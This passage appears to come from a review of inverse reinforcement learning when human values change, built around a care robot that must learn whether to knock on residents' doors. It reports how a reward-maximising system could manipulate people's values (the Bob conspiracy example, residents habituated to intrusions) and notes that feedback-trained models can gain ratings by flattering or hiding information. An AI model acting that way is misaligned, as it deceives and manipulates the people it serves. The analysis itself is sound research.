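- The meaning of a value changes. People once understood privacy mostly in terms of space, such as a room of one's own, and now often think of data.
- The specification changes. When the European Union outlawed battery cages, animal welfare didn't necessarily matter more than before, but animal housing had to meet new requirements.

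An old reward function could still work for the wind turbines. People already cared about health, so a learner that gave health the right weight would only need to find out how the noise affects it. The ban on battery cages is different, because the learner could not work out what the law now requires from new facts about the animals.

When people's behavior changes, the learner often can't tell from recordings whether their priorities changed or they learned a new fact. Suppose nurses stop knocking on residents' doors at night. They may have decided that sleep matters more than privacy. Or they may have found out that a knock makes some residents get up in the dark and fall, in which case they still weigh privacy against injury as before. To tell the difference, the learner would need to observe the nurses at the door of a resident who can't get out of bed, where they should still knock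 if falls are the reason. But the learner will look for this case only if falls are already among its hypotheses.

Giles and Chan point out that people also change what they do while they get used to a new system, even if they want the same things throughout. If the home installs doorbells and people spend a week confused about when to ring them, that doesn't mean their moral rules have changed.

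Beliefs can also change long before behaviour does. In what the philosopher Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, everyone follows a norm because they think the others approve of it, even if nobody does. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) repeats Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting, which is more common than support for it would suggest in most of the countries surveyed. A learner watching such a community would infer a strong commitment to the norm. If people then discovered one another's real views, the practice could collapse without anybody changing their mind.

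### How much to remember

When a rule really has changed, the learner has to stop relying on its old recordings. A very simple learner might do whatever the majority of its recordings show. After 100 recordings of nurses going straight in, it needs 101 of nurses waiting before it switches. After 1,000 it would need 1,001, so a learner with more experience takes longer to switch. If it keeps only the last 20 recordings, it switches after 11 new ones, because only nine old ones are left.

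The drawback of a short memory is a less certain estimate. If a share *p* of visits follows the old custom, the standard error of an estimate from *n* recordings is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is at most 0.05 for 100 recordings and 0.11 for 20. Suppose the rule hasn't changed but the nurses break it on 30% of visits. The chance that most of the last 100 recordings show a breach is about one in 100,000. For the last 20 it is 1.7%, so a robot that checked a fresh set of 20 every day would wrongly drop the rule about six times a year.

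Instead of deleting recordings, a learner can let their influence fade. It counts each recording as 1 if the nurse waits and 0 otherwise, and updates its estimate of how often nurses wait by

new estimate = old estimate + μ × (latest recording − old estimate)

If the step size μ shrinks as 1/*n*, the estimate is the ordinary average of all the recordings, and the learner again needs 101 to switch. With μ fixed at 0.1, the estimate rises from 0 to above one half after seven recordings. Its standard error is about the same as with a memory of 20, but a short run of lapses distorts it more easily. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an IRL algorithm that uses a constant step size to track a changing reward. The reward jumps at random between several versions, and the algorithm doesn't need the jump rate as an input.

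The best memory length depends on how fast the rules change, and researchers disagree about how fast that is. According to van de Poel, Hofstede holds that cultural values typically take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. Inglehart argues that people form their values before adulthood, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. Other studies have found faster change, for instance during the coronavirus pandemic. But a nursing home can change its rule about knocking with one memo. A robot with a memory long enough to suit slowly changing cultural values would keep following the old rule for months, unless it could also read the memo.

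### Rewards that vary over time

Most IRL methods for changing rewards deal with changes of goal within minutes or hours, and several of them come from research on mice. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that an animal's goals drift slowly. Their model combines a few "goal maps", each of which gives every place a fixed reward:

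rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜu₁(s) + α₂,ₜu₂(s) + …

Here *u* is a map and α its weight at time *t*. Each weight equals the previous one plus a small random change. On a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, a separate reward for every square and step would require 1,250 unknown numbers, while two goal maps with changing weights require only 150.

In a simulation with 200 recordings, the method accurately recovered both the maps and the changing weights. Ashwood and colleagues then applied it to ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours exploring a labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. It found one map centred on the water and another centred on the mice's home.

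A model of slow drift might suit a custom that fades over years, but not a rule that changes overnight. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead assumes abrupt switches between a few fixed goals. It found that thirsty mice in the same labyrinth first headed for the water, then returned to the entrance once they had drunk enough. In its model, the next goal depends only on the present one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues let the next goal depend on earlier events too, and their model described animal behaviour better than models without this history.

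In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a small neural network to learn which parts of the past matter. They tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier. They didn't give the network the number of collisions, but its estimate of the agent's goal followed that number closely. On the mouse data, the method predicted new behaviour better than Ke and colleagues' method, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73, where closer to zero is better. It also divided recordings of a robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling without labels. But it needs the complete recordings, so it isn't designed to detect changes as they happen.

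A learner may also miss changes because it has too little data. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation of behaviour that needs the fewest changes in reward. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extends each period for as long as one reward function can explain the behaviour, and starts a new period when none can. In a simulated grid, the reward changed five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 recordings, 3.5 from a million, and all five from eight million. It never found more changes than there were, so its errors make the rules look more stable than they are.

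Each of those recordings contained the same five changes at the same five moments. The mice, too, repeatedly became thirsty and drank. A nursing home's rule about knocking changes only once, so its robot can't learn what a change looks like from thousands of examples. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (2023) comes closer to the home's situation, because it also lets rewards evolve from one recording to the next.

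Continual, or lifelong, IRL updates the learner as new demonstrations arrive. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) describes a robot that stores a set of typical strategies. It represents each new demonstration as a mixture of these if it can, and otherwise adds a new strategy. On three simulated control tasks, the method earned 57% more reward on average than the best comparison methods, and it also handled a sequence of 100 demonstrations. It assumes that people are doing the same task in different styles, so after a change of rule it would keep "go straight in" as a valid style alongside "wait for an answer", and might use it for any nurse who didn't know the rule had changed.

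### Values that the machine can influence

These methods try to keep up with changes that happen independently of the learner. But a robot that visits residents every day can also change what they are willing to accept. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In this model, θ stands for everything that affects how a person judges the machine's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. It can change at every step:

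T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The machine's action *a* therefore affects both the next state of the world and the next state of the person's mind.

In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. His ratings total +100 after three steps, so a system that maximises them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

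The care robot could do something similar to the residents' sense of privacy. Suppose they rate each visit after a knock at 0.5. They rate the first ten unannounced visits at −3 each, but then get used to them and rate the rest at 1, because help arrives sooner. Over *N* visits, always knocking is worth 0.5*N*, while never knocking is worth

−30 + (N − 10) = N − 40

This exceeds 0.5*N* whenever *N* is above 80. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for two possible states of mind when the change is permanent. If the person's average rating after the change is higher than the best average the machine can achieve without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

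Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A recommender system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later.

Following people's *current* values therefore gives the machine a reason to change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy. It could follow their *past* values instead. A robot that kept to the residents' original ratings would never start walking in on them. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep feeding them to him, and would draw him back to them if he stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because Bob will say he wants more of the same content.

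Following a person's past values can also conflict with what they value now. In an example Carroll and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if an assistant encourages him until he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that follows his original ambition will keep him writing poems anyway, even though each step is worth −10 by his new standards.

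*Future* values have the advantage of hindsight, which often improves people's judgment, but they give earlier objections no weight. If only the residents' final ratings count, even the first ten intrusions are worth 1 each, and never knocking becomes the better policy after about ten visits instead of 80. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A model trained this way can get a high rating by flattering people or hiding information from them.

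The remaining candidate is the values people would endorse on *reflection*. Van de Poel gives the example of smokers who want a cigarette but wish they didn't. Similarly, a resident may no longer mind intrusions but regret that they stopped minding. This seems the most attractive standard, but somebody has to decide what counts as proper reflection, and van de Poel notes that people's desires about their own desires can also be unethical. Derek's case is a problem for this standard too, because pursuing the values someone endorses can still turn them into someone who rejects those values.

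Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that lets the machine influence people only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing, as judged from every state of mind those people could reach. The rule forbids unannounced entry, because the residents as they originally were would judge it worse than doing nothing. But in Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared either rewarded undesirable influence in some example or was too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and assume that the machine knows everyone's reward functions, but this assumption makes the result stronger, since a real machine would also have to learn them.

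The numbers don't determine which influences are bad, either. Carroll and colleagues show that influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's. A teacher who overcomes a pupil's dislike of reading also turns low ratings into high ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could cover a whole society if its changing reward functions stood for collective preferences instead of one person's.

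### Designing for change

Engineers can prepare for new values without predicting them. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend monitoring a technology throughout its life and three strategies for its design:

- **Adaptability** means that people can alter the technology itself. The home could change the robot's rule about waiting without replacing the robot.
- **Flexibility in use** means that people can use the same product in different ways. Their example is a thermostat that residents can also set by hand. A care robot could let a nurse take over at any door.
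- **Value robustness** means that the design is good enough under several sets of values. Suppose going straight in scores 10 under the old rule and 0 under the new one, always waiting scores 4 and 10, and waiting ten seconds scores 8 and 7. Waiting ten seconds has the best average, although it isn't the best choice under either rule.

*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning the reward separately from the policy, so that people could inspect the reward model, edit it and use it to train several robots. Many IRL methods instead train a policy while they infer the reward. The proposed system learns directly from recordings of the expert, and from examples of bad behaviour if it has any. It scores each situation by how well it fits the expert's recordings, and a separate function converts the score into a reward.

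When a rule changed, staff could adjust the conversion function, add corrective examples or try "unlearning", a family of techniques for removing the influence of particular training data. Malomgré and Simoens put these edits through a cycle of checks they call the Alignment Flywheel. Automated testers search for situations that the model scores wrongly, and a human expert decides which are real flaws. A correction takes effect only after it has survived new attacks, passed tests on known good behaviour and received the expert's approval.

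This is still a plan, which Malomgré and Simoens illustrate in a 3D toy world where a model trained on a few expert samples generalised wrongly in one area and the cycle corrected it. They report no measurements of how reliable the edits are, whether the reward model works for different robots, or how much of the expert's time the checks take. Their larger claims, such as a "living value system" in which agents propose new norms and the cycle audits them, remain untested. They also acknowledge that models that store individual examples are easy to edit but often handle complex inputs poorly, while deep neural networks generalise better but may lose other things they have learned when edited.

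In ordinary use, Malomgré and Simoens would add the learned reward as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A robot that planned well would therefore still break a moral rule whenever doing so brought more task reward. Malomgré and Simoens reserve a hard penalty for policies that are already unsafe, and a rule about privacy would need something like that penalty from the start. Someone also has to notice when a rule changes, because the old recordings will count as expert behaviour until a person marks them as out of date.

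### When standards get worse

A learner that adapts quickly to better rules will adapt just as quickly to worse ones. Suppose the care home cuts its staff, and the nurses stop knocking because they have no time. A robot that remembers its last 20 recordings will stop knocking after 11 recordings of this, which look the same as recordings from a home where residents have asked staff to come straight in. A longer memory would delay improvements as much as declines. A robot that remembered 1,000 recordings of nurses tying confused residents to their chairs would need 1,001 recordings of better care before it stopped helping to tie them.

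Van de Poel says that a change in people's values can be moral progress, moral regress or neutral, and that sometimes we can't tell which. Whether regress is possible depends on what values are. If values are whatever people desire, they change when the desires do, and it is hard to say that the later ones are worse. If they are independent of what anyone thinks, a whole society can get them wrong, but it is hard to explain how anyone knows what they are. Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, which people can be justified in changing when they have new information or experience.

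Before it updates the robot, the home can check why nurses have stopped knocking at night. Nurses who stopped because of falls can point to the falls, but those who stopped because they were short of time have learned nothing new about how much privacy matters. The recordings don't show the reason, so the robot should have to ask for it.

The home could also let different parts of the robot's behaviour change at different speeds. The robot might learn from a few visits how long each resident takes to answer the door, but change the rule about waiting only after the people responsible have decided to and recorded why. It could adopt new protections at once and drop old ones only after such a decision. This seems better than any single memory length, though it isn't always clear which rule protects people more. For example, waiting for an answer protects privacy but delays help.

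None of this is enough if the standards of the people responsible have declined. If a care home decided, by its proper procedures, that residents with dementia no longer needed privacy, an adaptable robot would comply. A robot that refused such a change would also refuse one that corrected a mistake in its own rules. Many constitutions make a few basic rights much harder to change than ordinary laws, and a designer could protect parts of a reward function in the same way. But the designer would have to choose those parts using the moral beliefs of the time, and any mistakes in the protected parts would be the hardest to correct.
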